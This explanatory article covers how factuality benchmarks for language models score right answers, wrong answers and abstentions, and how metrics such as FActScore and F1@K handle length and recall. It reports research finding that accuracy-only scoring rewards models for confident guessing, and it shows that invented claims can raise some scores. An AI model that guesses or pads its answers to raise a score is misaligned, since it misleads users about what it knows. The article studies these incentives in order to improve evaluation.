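The models tie because model A attempted 34 more questions than model B and got 17 more right and 17 more wrong, which cancel out when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Model A scores higher if the penalty for errors is smaller than that, and model B scores higher if it is larger. With a penalty of 3 points per error, both models score below zero, which is the score of a model that always abstains.

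A model can raise its accuracy among attempts by declining more questions. SimpleQA's F-score limits this by taking the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy among attempts, which is low if either is low.

### What an 86% hallucination rate means

Model A's results are those of GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, on AA-Omniscience. This benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57%, the best of any model, and a net score of 20. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of wrong answers, so 37% of the answers were wrong. The remaining 6% were abstentions or partly correct answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses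 that were not fully correct, which is 37 ÷ 43, or 86%. The newsletter article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives 85.53% for the next-highest reasoning setting.

GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86%, but only about 39% of its answers were false. The rate is the share of questions answered wrongly among those the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. GPT-5.5 had such a high rate despite having the highest accuracy because it rarely declined the questions it couldn't answer correctly. A model that never declines has a rate of 100%, whether it gets 10 questions out of 100 right or 99.

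If model B replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, its hallucination rate would rise from 20 ÷ 60 to 20 ÷ 59, because the denominator shrinks. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one or an abstention lowers the rate, but so does replacing a right answer with an abstention. A model therefore never lowers its rate by answering a question it would otherwise have declined, and it would score a perfect 0% by declining everything. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%, though it is a very small model that would be a poor choice for factual knowledge.

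A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are more reliable. In the first results from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. These figures imply that GPT-5 answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and Haiku about 22%. But Haiku also got far fewer right, so about 58% of its attempts were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. A reader would have had about the same reason to doubt an answer from either model. Haiku's advantage was that it answered fewer than half as many questions. The paper calls Haiku more reliable than models of similar accuracy, which is a fairer comparison.

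You can calculate the three shares for other models in the same way, from any two of the published scores. The table shows rounded percentages of all questions, and "neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Original version, April 2026* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |
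| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 | 50% |
| *Version 1.1, October 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, so these rows can't be compared directly with the first three. The contrast between models A and B reappears in the new version, and it is sharper. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but it gives more than four wrong answers for each one from Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads on the net score. Fable is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is less than about half the reward for a right answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on the net score, so its accuracy must be below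 50%.

OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also appears to decline more readily than GPT-5.5. It led the original version in September 2026 with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than the third-placed model's 65%, so its hallucination rate can't have been much above 60%. Part of the improvement could come from a change in the test, since Artificial Analysis (2026) updated AA-Omniscience and several other evaluations in August and reported that better grading raised scores slightly.

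The way a combined ranking weights a benchmark's scores can also change which model leads. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the machine learning writer Raschka, version 5.0 of the index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to the "non-hallucination rate", presumably one minus the hallucination rate. Model A would earn 6.4 of these 15 points and model B 7.3. If all 15 points depended on accuracy, model A would lead by 8.6 to 6.0.

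### When a guess pays

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, when

*p* > *L* ÷ (1 + *L*)

| Cost of an error (*L*) | Answer only if confidence is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
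| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative points by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t*, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A credit of 0.75 is equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. With that credit, model A would score 61.5 out of 100, model B would score 70, and a model that always abstained would score 75, the same order as before.

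Accuracy corresponds to the first row of the table. It has no penalty for wrong answers, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. The F-score discourages guessing a little, but the threshold depends on the model's current score. An extra attempt raises the expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than roughly half the current F-score. Model A should therefore guess whenever its confidence is above about 29%, and model B whenever its confidence is above 25%. The threshold cannot exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest F-scores.

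This is the core of the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), the successor to their 2025 preprint. The argument has two parts. The first concerns the initial stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern that would let a model infer them. If the training data mention such a fact only once, the model has little chance of learning it reliably. Under simplifying assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts without a pattern that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

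In the second part of the preprint, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't remove these errors, even though a model could say it doesn't know. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. If one model signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, and a second is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure, the second will score higher on any test that counts only right answers. Developers who choose between models by accuracy will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses.

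To show how common it is for tests to reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it didn't give much. Its 10-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, which can include hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. The sample is small and the researchers chose it themselves, but it includes several benchmarks that developers routinely report, such as GPQA and SWE-bench. Adding another hallucination test therefore won't change much while most of the scores developers compete on still reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests instead.

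### Risk and coverage

A risk-coverage curve describes a model at every level of willingness to answer, whereas a single score describes it at only one. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the questions by the model's confidence, starts with those it is most confident about, and gradually adds the rest. At each step, the curve plots the share of answers that are wrong (the risk) against the share of questions answered (the coverage).

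Models A and B could be points on one such curve. The table shows a hypothetical model that answers more or fewer of the 100 questions while its knowledge stays the same.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Risk | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most confident | 18 | 2 | 10% | 16 | +12 |
| 60 (model B) | 40 | 20 | 33% | 20 | −20 |
| 94 (model A) | 57 | 37 | 39% | 20 | −54 |
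| All 100 | 58 | 42 | 42% | 16 | −68 |

The whole difference in accuracy between models A and B here comes from where each model stops answering, though accuracy alone would suggest that A knew much more. If one model's curve lies below another's at every level of coverage, that model is better at any penalty, because it gets fewer wrong for the same number of answers. If the curves cross, which model is better depends on the penalty.

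Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, says that a system should answer when its probability of being right exceeds a threshold set by the penalty for an error, and decline otherwise. No other policy based on the same probabilities has a higher expected score. The rule applies to each question separately, so high average accuracy does not justify a doubtful answer. In the example, model B answers 40 questions beyond the first 20 and gets 22 of them right, or 55%. Those 40 questions are worth attempting when the threshold is 50% but not when it is 75%.

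Drawing the curve only requires the model's confidence to put the questions in a sensible order, but Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested a method in which the model lists the information it needs to answer a question, rates its confidence in each item from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a cutoff. The study tested eleven models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

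| Cutoff | Coverage | Accuracy among attempts | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reason, then answer) | 100% | 86.9% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.8 | 93.7% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 87.6% | 89.7% | 8.9% |

Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 made almost no difference, which suggests that the models' average ratings rarely fell in that range. These results support Şenol's choice not to treat the cutoff as a calibrated probability.

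At a cutoff of 0.9, the method lowered the share of wrong answers by 4.2 points, but it also lowered the share of right answers by about 8. The models' net score was 70 points with the method and would have been 74 without it. The method helps only if an error loses roughly twice as many points as a right answer gains. Şenol calls the last column of the table the "hallucination rate". Model A's rate is 37% by that definition and 86% by Artificial Analysis' definition, so readers can't know from the name alone what was measured.

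### Stating the rule in the question

A model can apply the right threshold only if the prompt includes the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", which adds the scoring rule to each question. With a penalty of 1, for example, the question would include a note that a wrong answer loses a point and an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the instruction would be to always give a best guess.

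They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question normally and also with a consistency check meant to reduce hallucinations, in which it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first one. Otherwise, it said "I don't know". Each cell in the table shows the score without the check, then the score with it.

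| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

Without a stated rule, the check greatly reduced errors. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% of all questions to 9%, and GPT-5's from 44% to 14% (calculated as accuracy minus net score). But accuracy also fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. With the rule stated, the check improved every score in the table and also helped at penalties of 3 and 9.

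The check raised the net score whether or not the models knew the rule, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile. When the stated rule had no penalty, Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure. The models had been told never to abstain, so they chose the better of their two answers instead of checking whether the answers agreed. That procedure produced the small accuracy gains in the fourth column. A check that ended in "I don't know" would presumably have lowered accuracy there too.

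The benefit of stating the rule is clearer in the scores without the check. Telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. It had been declining about a third of the questions, so much of its apparent shortfall in knowledge came from not guessing.

In a separate run with two smaller models, stating the rule reversed their order:

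| | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Once both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. The table also suggests that the questions it had been declining were mostly ones it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test, but its correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points, which implies that it got roughly one in ten of those extra questions right. Declining them was sensible at every penalty in the experiment except zero.

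The larger models were much less cautious than the stated rules required. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, which happens exactly when accuracy among attempts is below the break-even threshold. Under the rule to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, fewer than 90% of these models' answers were right, and they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

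### Whether models follow the stated rule

In all but one case, the models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which is at least the right direction. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that smaller open models responded much less to the threshold. The main test used short factual questions and the wording proposed by Kalai and colleagues. It covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training.

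With a stated threshold of 75%, these models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with this line in place should have produced more abstentions, but the rate fell by 0.8 points. Abstention had little room to rise with the line in place, but the same change in threshold also lowered it without the line, by 5.5 points.

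Some individual decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure, but models sometimes answered instead. On average, 13.5% of questions had at least one such reversal, and for one model about 40% did. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake.

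Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold held at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Giving the models permission to abstain, without any threshold, led to a rate of 55%.

These failures could arise because the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some partly relied on their own opinion of the answer, so the test doesn't measure only the ability to apply a threshold. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to decide whether to give their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased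 their abstentions by only about 3 points.

An alternative is to leave the threshold out of the prompt and apply it afterwards. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a more accurate probability, and kept the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage then fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% of questions at 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. This clearly beat letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line at the lowest threshold, but the difference was small or uncertain at the higher ones. When Moon derived the conversion from one set of trivia questions (TriviaQA) and applied it to another with more obscure subjects (PopQA), the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining. The probabilities that Chow's rule needs may therefore have to be re-estimated for each kind of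 question.

This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it doesn't cover the largest commercial models. Moon also reviews earlier tests that include some of them. In one, by Kumaran and colleagues, large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure. Together, these results suggest that the most capable models adjust somewhat to a stated rule but don't follow it closely, and that small models may react mainly to the mention of abstaining.

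### When the option itself causes abstention

If models abstain more just because a prompt mentions abstention, a higher abstention rate doesn't show that they have become better at recognizing what they don't know. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens by adding "Unknown" as an extra choice to questions that all had a definite answer. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

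Adding "Unknown" as an option on true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The largest drop was for GPT-5.4-nano on one set of logic problems, from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" instead had nearly the same effect. In one reply, the model wrote that it was choosing "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. But adding "Unknown" made little difference on questions with four possible answers.

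Ling and colleagues then asked the abandoned questions again without the extra choice, and the models got about 66% of them right. They conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than inability. That is fair if a wrong answer loses no more points than a right answer gains, since 66% is above the 50% threshold. But random guessing would get half of these questions right, so the models were far from certain of the answers. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%, and the models would have scored higher by declining all of these questions than by answering them all.

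The true-or-false questions also differ from tests such as SimpleQA. They ask whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements, and "unknown" can be a correct answer when the statements don't settle the matter. Offering a third choice may have implied that some of the questions were like that. When asked why they had abstained, the models answered at least 94.6% of the time that the question couldn't be answered. So the experiment doesn't show how often an "I don't know" option would cause needless abstention on questions of fact. Moon's result with the "I abstain" line is closer to that case, and the effect was even larger.

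An evaluation that states its scoring rule should therefore include, as controls, a version that allows abstention without giving a threshold and versions with at least two different thresholds but otherwise identical wording. Only a change in the model's behavior between thresholds is evidence that it is responding to the penalty. Moon also recommends checking which questions a model declines, because it could abstain at the expected rate but still decline questions it should have answered and answer ones it should have declined.

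### Users who state no penalty

People who ask an assistant a question rarely say how sure it needs to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are therefore closer to real use. The same model can behave very differently on the two kinds of test. GPT-5-mini left 63% of questions unanswered when it saw only the question and 1.5% when told to guess. The result with guessing is better evidence of what the model knows, while the result with only the question is better evidence of what a user would see.

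When a question doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer, the model has to judge from context how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator. A test could give each question its own hidden penalty to measure whether a model is more careful when an error would do more harm. But someone would have to decide how much worse one error is than another, which Kalai and colleagues concede is difficult. Their scheme also recognizes only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so it has no category for a hedged guess.

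For ordinary questions, an evaluator can report the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and let readers choose their own penalty for wrong answers. On the April 2026 figures from AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 scores higher than Claude Opus 4.7 if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.65 of the credit for a right one, and lower if the penalty is larger. Someone collecting ideas to check later might reasonably choose GPT-5.5, while someone who would act on the answer without checking it should probably choose Opus.

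## Counting what an answer leaves out

Min and colleagues give an example of a biography that is accurate but incomplete. It says that the father of Mary I of England annulled his marriage to her mother, that Mary lost her place in the line of succession, that her half-brother Edward VI succeeded their father in 1547, and that she became queen in 1553. It leaves out how she got back into the line of succession. Its factual precision is still high because precision depends only on the claims in the response.

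Scoring on precision alone therefore favors answers that make few claims, which is why the five-claim answer in the twenty-fact example scored 95% and the full one only 77.5%. After studying response length, Zhao and colleagues called for metrics that also measure coverage of the facts.

Precision does not measure factual recall, which is the share of the facts a good answer should contain that the response states correctly. Recall is harder to measure because someone has to decide what those facts are, whereas the claims counted for precision come from the response itself.

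### A penalty for very short answers

The definition of FActScore has no term for length, but the software that Min and colleagues released penalizes responses with fewer than ten claims by default. The code, which is mirrored on uithub, multiplies the precision of a response with *n* claims by

e^(1 − 10/*n*), if *n* is 10 or less

The multiplier is 1 for ten claims, 0.78 for eight, 0.37 for five and 0.02 for two. The five-claim answer in the example would fall from 0.95 to 0.35, well below the long answer's 0.775. An answer with all ten reliable facts would keep its 0.95, because the penalty applies only to answers with fewer than ten claims, or about two sentences.

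The penalty depends on the number of claims, whether or not they are true. If the model added five invented claims to its five-claim answer, precision would drop to 47.5%, but the penalty would disappear and the score would rise from 0.35 to 0.475.

Min and colleagues say the penalty usually doesn't change how systems rank, unless some of them always write very short responses. The software reports the score with and without the penalty, so a paper that quotes a FActScore should say which one it used. This matters more because another default leaves abstention detection off. If the software split an undetected "I don't know" into two claims, the response would score at most 0.02 with the penalty, instead of being dropped from the average.

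### F1@K

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced F1@K along with SAFE and the LongFact prompts. It sets a quota of *K* supported claims. If a response makes *n* claims and *S* of them are supported,

precision = *S* ÷ *n*

recall = min(*S* ÷ *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is a harmonic mean, like SimpleQA's F-score, and is set to zero if no claim is supported. The table applies the formula to the twenty-fact example, using the expected number of correct claims as *S*.

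| Answer | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: five reliable facts | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| All ten reliable facts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Long: all twenty facts | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Whether the short answer scores higher than the long one depends on *K*. The short answer is ahead at *K* = 5, but the long one is slightly ahead at *K* = 6. The answer with ten reliable facts scores higher than both until *K* reaches 12, when the long answer overtakes it.

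The quota also determines when adding a doubtful claim improves the score. Until a response has *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*n* + *K*). As with SimpleQA's F-score, an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. At *K* = 10, the short answer scores 0.63, so adding any claim with a better than 32% chance of being true would help. Once the response has met the quota, recall can't rise, and a new claim helps only if its chance of being true is higher than the response's current precision.

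Song and colleagues use F1@K for VeriScore. For each type of prompt, they set *K* to the median number of claims extracted from the responses of all 16 models they tested. *K* was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, 24 for continuations of non-fiction books, 21 for each of two sets of Reddit questions, and 11 for prompts users gave ChatGPT.

These quotas reflect how much the tested models write, which may differ from how much a question needs. If an evaluator added several wordy models, *K* would rise and the brief models' scores would fall, even though their answers hadn't changed. One quota also covers every prompt of a given type, so a biography of a little-known judge needs as many facts as one of a president.

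Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favors longer outputs, and their results include a likely example. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 8.6 sentences per response and a VeriScore of 43.5, while the June version averaged 16.0 sentences and a VeriScore of 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the gap in scores to the effect of shorter responses on recall. They also point out that to-the-point answers lose marks when other models add extra information to theirs, and they consider it debatable whether longer responses are always better.

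*Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main metric, also describes *K* differently, as the median number of supported claims, while Song and colleagues used all extracted claims. At the 55% support rate from the human check of VeriScore's claims, a *K* of 26 based on all extracted claims would fall to about 14 if only supported claims counted. A response with 14 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.61 with a *K* of 26 and 0.82 with a *K* of 14. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same *K*.

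### True but irrelevant claims

Any supported claim counts toward the quota, whether or not it helps answer the question. In the earlier padding example, ten trivial claims raised a response's precision from 50% to 67%. If *K* is 20, they raise its F1@K from 0.50 to 0.80, because they also complete the quota. A correction meant to stop models from saying too little can therefore reward padding more than precision alone does.

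The quota also gives every omission the same weight. The biography of Mary I leaves out her return to the line of succession, but it would score the same if it left out a minor courtier's name instead.

*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls this way of estimating recall coarse and potentially unreliable. It proposes three metrics that compare a response with a collection of reference texts to find what is missing. In one, a language model directly lists the facts that the response omits. Another breaks the text into statements, filters them for relevance and connects them in a graph to find the gaps.

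### Recall against a list of important facts

Jafari and colleagues replace the quota with a list of facts for each prompt. Their system retrieves documents about the subject, extracts short factual statements from each passage, and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. The system rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them, in most cases simply by adding them:

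importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

It ranks the facts by importance and can drop the least important ones. Another model call checks whether the response states or clearly implies each remaining fact, without using outside knowledge. Unweighted recall is the share of facts the response covers, and weighted recall is the share of total importance those facts carry.

Here is how this might work for the biography of Mary I, with invented ratings:

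| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She became queen in July 1553 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| She regained her place in the line of succession | 4 | 4 | 1.50 | No |
| Edward VI succeeded their father in 1547 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | Yes |

Unweighted recall is 67%, and weighted recall is 65% (2.75 ÷ 4.25). If the biography had left out Edward's succession instead, unweighted recall would still be 67%, but weighted recall would be 82%. Padding the biography with trivial facts wouldn't raise either score, because those facts aren't on the list.

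Jafari and colleagues tested their six models on the 183 biographies, 200 LongFact prompts, and 200 prompts from LongForm, a dataset of writing instructions generated from existing documents. They used Wikipedia as the source for the biographies and Google Search for LongFact. The table shows the range across the six models, with all facts weighted equally.

| Prompts | Average facts on the list | Precision | Recall |
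|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3% to 14.1% | 3.0% to 10.9% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6% to 38.6% | 30.3% to 44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1% to 33.4% | 4.4% to 8.5% |

They conclude that models generally do much better on precision than on recall. That fits the LongForm results, but the gap in biographies is only a few points, and on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. They also find that models cover a few highly important facts fairly well but cover the full set less reliably.

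Longer answers brought little extra recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher (44.4% against 42.6%), while its precision was ten points lower (28.6% against 38.6%). If recall were scored against a quota of supported claims, some of the extra text could have earned credit even if it covered none of the important facts.

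The absolute recall figures are harder to trust. Even the best model's biographies covered only about one in nine of the facts on the list, which seems too low for a person with a Wikipedia page. One likely reason is the prompt used to extract the facts, which contains instructions to look for new insights or "something unusual about the topic" and to avoid general statements. A list built that way could leave out basic facts that a biography normally includes.

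The results also depend on what the search returns. If it finds a page about a different person with the same name, the list will contain facts that a good answer should omit, which will lower both recall and precision. If it misses the best source, the list may lack important facts, and an incomplete answer can look complete. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing, noisy or conflicting evidence can distort recall, and that errors in extraction and judging can distort it further. A person could check a sample of the lists before anyone uses them to compare models.

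Even a well-researched list doesn't suit every question. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the example of asking which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient. A good answer names enough of them, but no particular dish is essential, so two answers with no dishes in common can be equally good. An answer about how an everyday object developed can include every milestone but put them in the wrong order. The paper proposes a structured rubric that records importance, groups and order. *LongRecall* (2025), which assesses recall in steps, describes completeness in fully open-ended settings as an unsolved challenge.

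### Deleting claims with a guarantee

A system can also omit claims deliberately until the rest of the answer is likely to be right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee. The method splits an answer from GPT-4 into claims, estimates the model's confidence in each, and deletes those below a threshold.

The method sets the threshold using a sample of questions whose answers someone has checked. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold at and above which no false claims remain. With 99 questions and a target of 80%, it sorts the 99 thresholds and uses the 80th lowest.

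This works because a new question of the same kind also has a lowest safe threshold, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It has an 80% chance of being no higher than the 80th lowest in the sample. More generally, with *n* checked questions and an acceptable failure rate of α, the method uses the threshold ranked (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, which guarantees that

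P(no false claims remain) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new questions to come from the same population as the checked ones (strictly, they must be exchangeable). It is also an average over questions, so a system could meet an 80% target overall and still fail on most questions about obscure people. "False" means whatever the person or program that checked the sample counted as false, so grading mistakes carry over into the guarantee.

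Mohri and Hashimoto report that the share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore's biographies, from 78% to 93% on NaturalQuestions' factual questions, and from 75% to 95% on MATH's mathematics problems. Because these figures count whole answers, they correspond to the per-response error rate and can't be compared with precision scores.

Cutting claims can raise correctness, but it also removes content. An answer with no claims counts as correct, so a system could meet any correctness target by deleting everything. In the twenty-fact example, removing the ten weaker claims raises the chance of an error-free answer from 0.4% to 60% (0.95^10). To reach 80%, the model would have to keep only four claims, which would all be right 81% of the time. The reader would then get 3.8 correct facts on average, instead of 15.5 in the full answer.

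Mohri and Hashimoto say that their answers kept the majority of claims, which is possible because many real answers contain few doubtful claims. But a majority could mean 51% or 95%. Anyone who reports a guarantee of this kind should give the share of claims kept at each target, and preferably the share of correct claims lost.

Deletion can also damage what remains. If a system removes the third step of a mathematical solution, the fourth may no longer follow from the steps before it, even if it is true. Mohri and Hashimoto treat an answer as factual when each of its claims is factual. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends their method to require that the remaining claims also be coherent as a set.

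### Correct and incorrect claims as two axes

The simplest way to show both accuracy and coverage is to plot the number of correct claims per response against the number of incorrect claims. The table gives these counts for five of the models whose FActScores appear on the software's download page. Min and colleagues report the precision and the number of claims there. The last two columns multiply these figures, and the results are approximate because the precision is an average over responses.

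| Model | Precision | Supported claims per response | Unsupported claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.1% | 44.4 | 16.4 |
| ChatGPT | 71.6% | 26.5 | 10.5 |
| Alpaca 65B | 55.6% | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| InstructGPT | 52.8% | 14.6 | 13.1 |
| Vicuna 13B | 46.6% | 23.7 | 27.2 |

The models in the table date from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4 and ChatGPT had nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 gave about 18 more supported claims per biography and 6 more unsupported ones, a difference that is not visible from precision alone. ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT and Vicuna 13B on both measures, so those comparisons need no combined score.

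ChatGPT's responses contained more supported claims than Vicuna 13B's, although Vicuna made more claims per response (51 versus 37). Most of Vicuna's extra claims were unsupported. Vicuna still ranks higher by the number of claims per response, which the download page presents as a sign of factual recall.

The counts leave out prompts that a model declined. Vicuna 13B answered only 77% of the prompts, so averaged over all of them it made about 18 supported and 21 unsupported claims per prompt. An evaluator should publish the share of prompts each model answered with the chart. It would also be better for the first axis to count only relevant claims, or facts covered from a reference list, because otherwise padding makes a model look more informative.

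Some decisions still need a single number. A leaderboard has to put GPT-4 above or below ChatGPT, and a developer may need an automatic rule for choosing among hundreds of versions of a model. One option is to subtract a penalty for each incorrect claim:

score = correct claims − *L* × incorrect claims

As in the scoring of short answers, *L* is the number of points deducted for an error when a correct claim earns 1 point. In the twenty-fact example, going from five reliable facts to ten adds 4.75 correct claims and 0.25 incorrect ones, which raises the score if *L* is below 19. Going from ten to twenty adds 6 correct claims and 4 incorrect ones, which raises the score only if *L* is below 1.5.

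Based on the figures in the table, GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT if *L* is below about 3.1. With the other automatic grader that Min and colleagues recommend, the threshold is about 1.4. The two graders' scores for 12 models have a correlation of 0.99, but at *L* = 2 they rank GPT-4 and ChatGPT in opposite orders.

F1@K is a reasonable alternative when a task calls for a fairly predictable number of facts. The evaluator should choose *K* based on the task before seeing any responses, publish it, and check whether halving or doubling it changes the ranking.

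## Comparing answers at equal length

F1@K gives models credit for writing more, but it doesn't show which of two models would be more accurate if both wrote the same amount. Length control is any method meant to make that comparison. An evaluator can request a fixed length, cut long answers short, compare only responses of similar length, measure each model at several lengths, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it.

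### Asking for a fixed length

The simplest method is to specify a response length in the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o. Every response is then a complete answer that graders can score in the usual way.

The method assumes that models write answers of the requested length. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026), a study of ways to shorten answers, reports that instructions to be concise work inconsistently across models. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models often use more words than they need when a prompt explicitly asks them not to. Fujikawa and Sato found that raising the technical limit on output did not make answers longer, so they had to ask for a length in the prompt. If two models write 180 and 320 words in response to a request for 200, their scores still reflect different lengths, so the evaluator should publish each model's actual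 average length.

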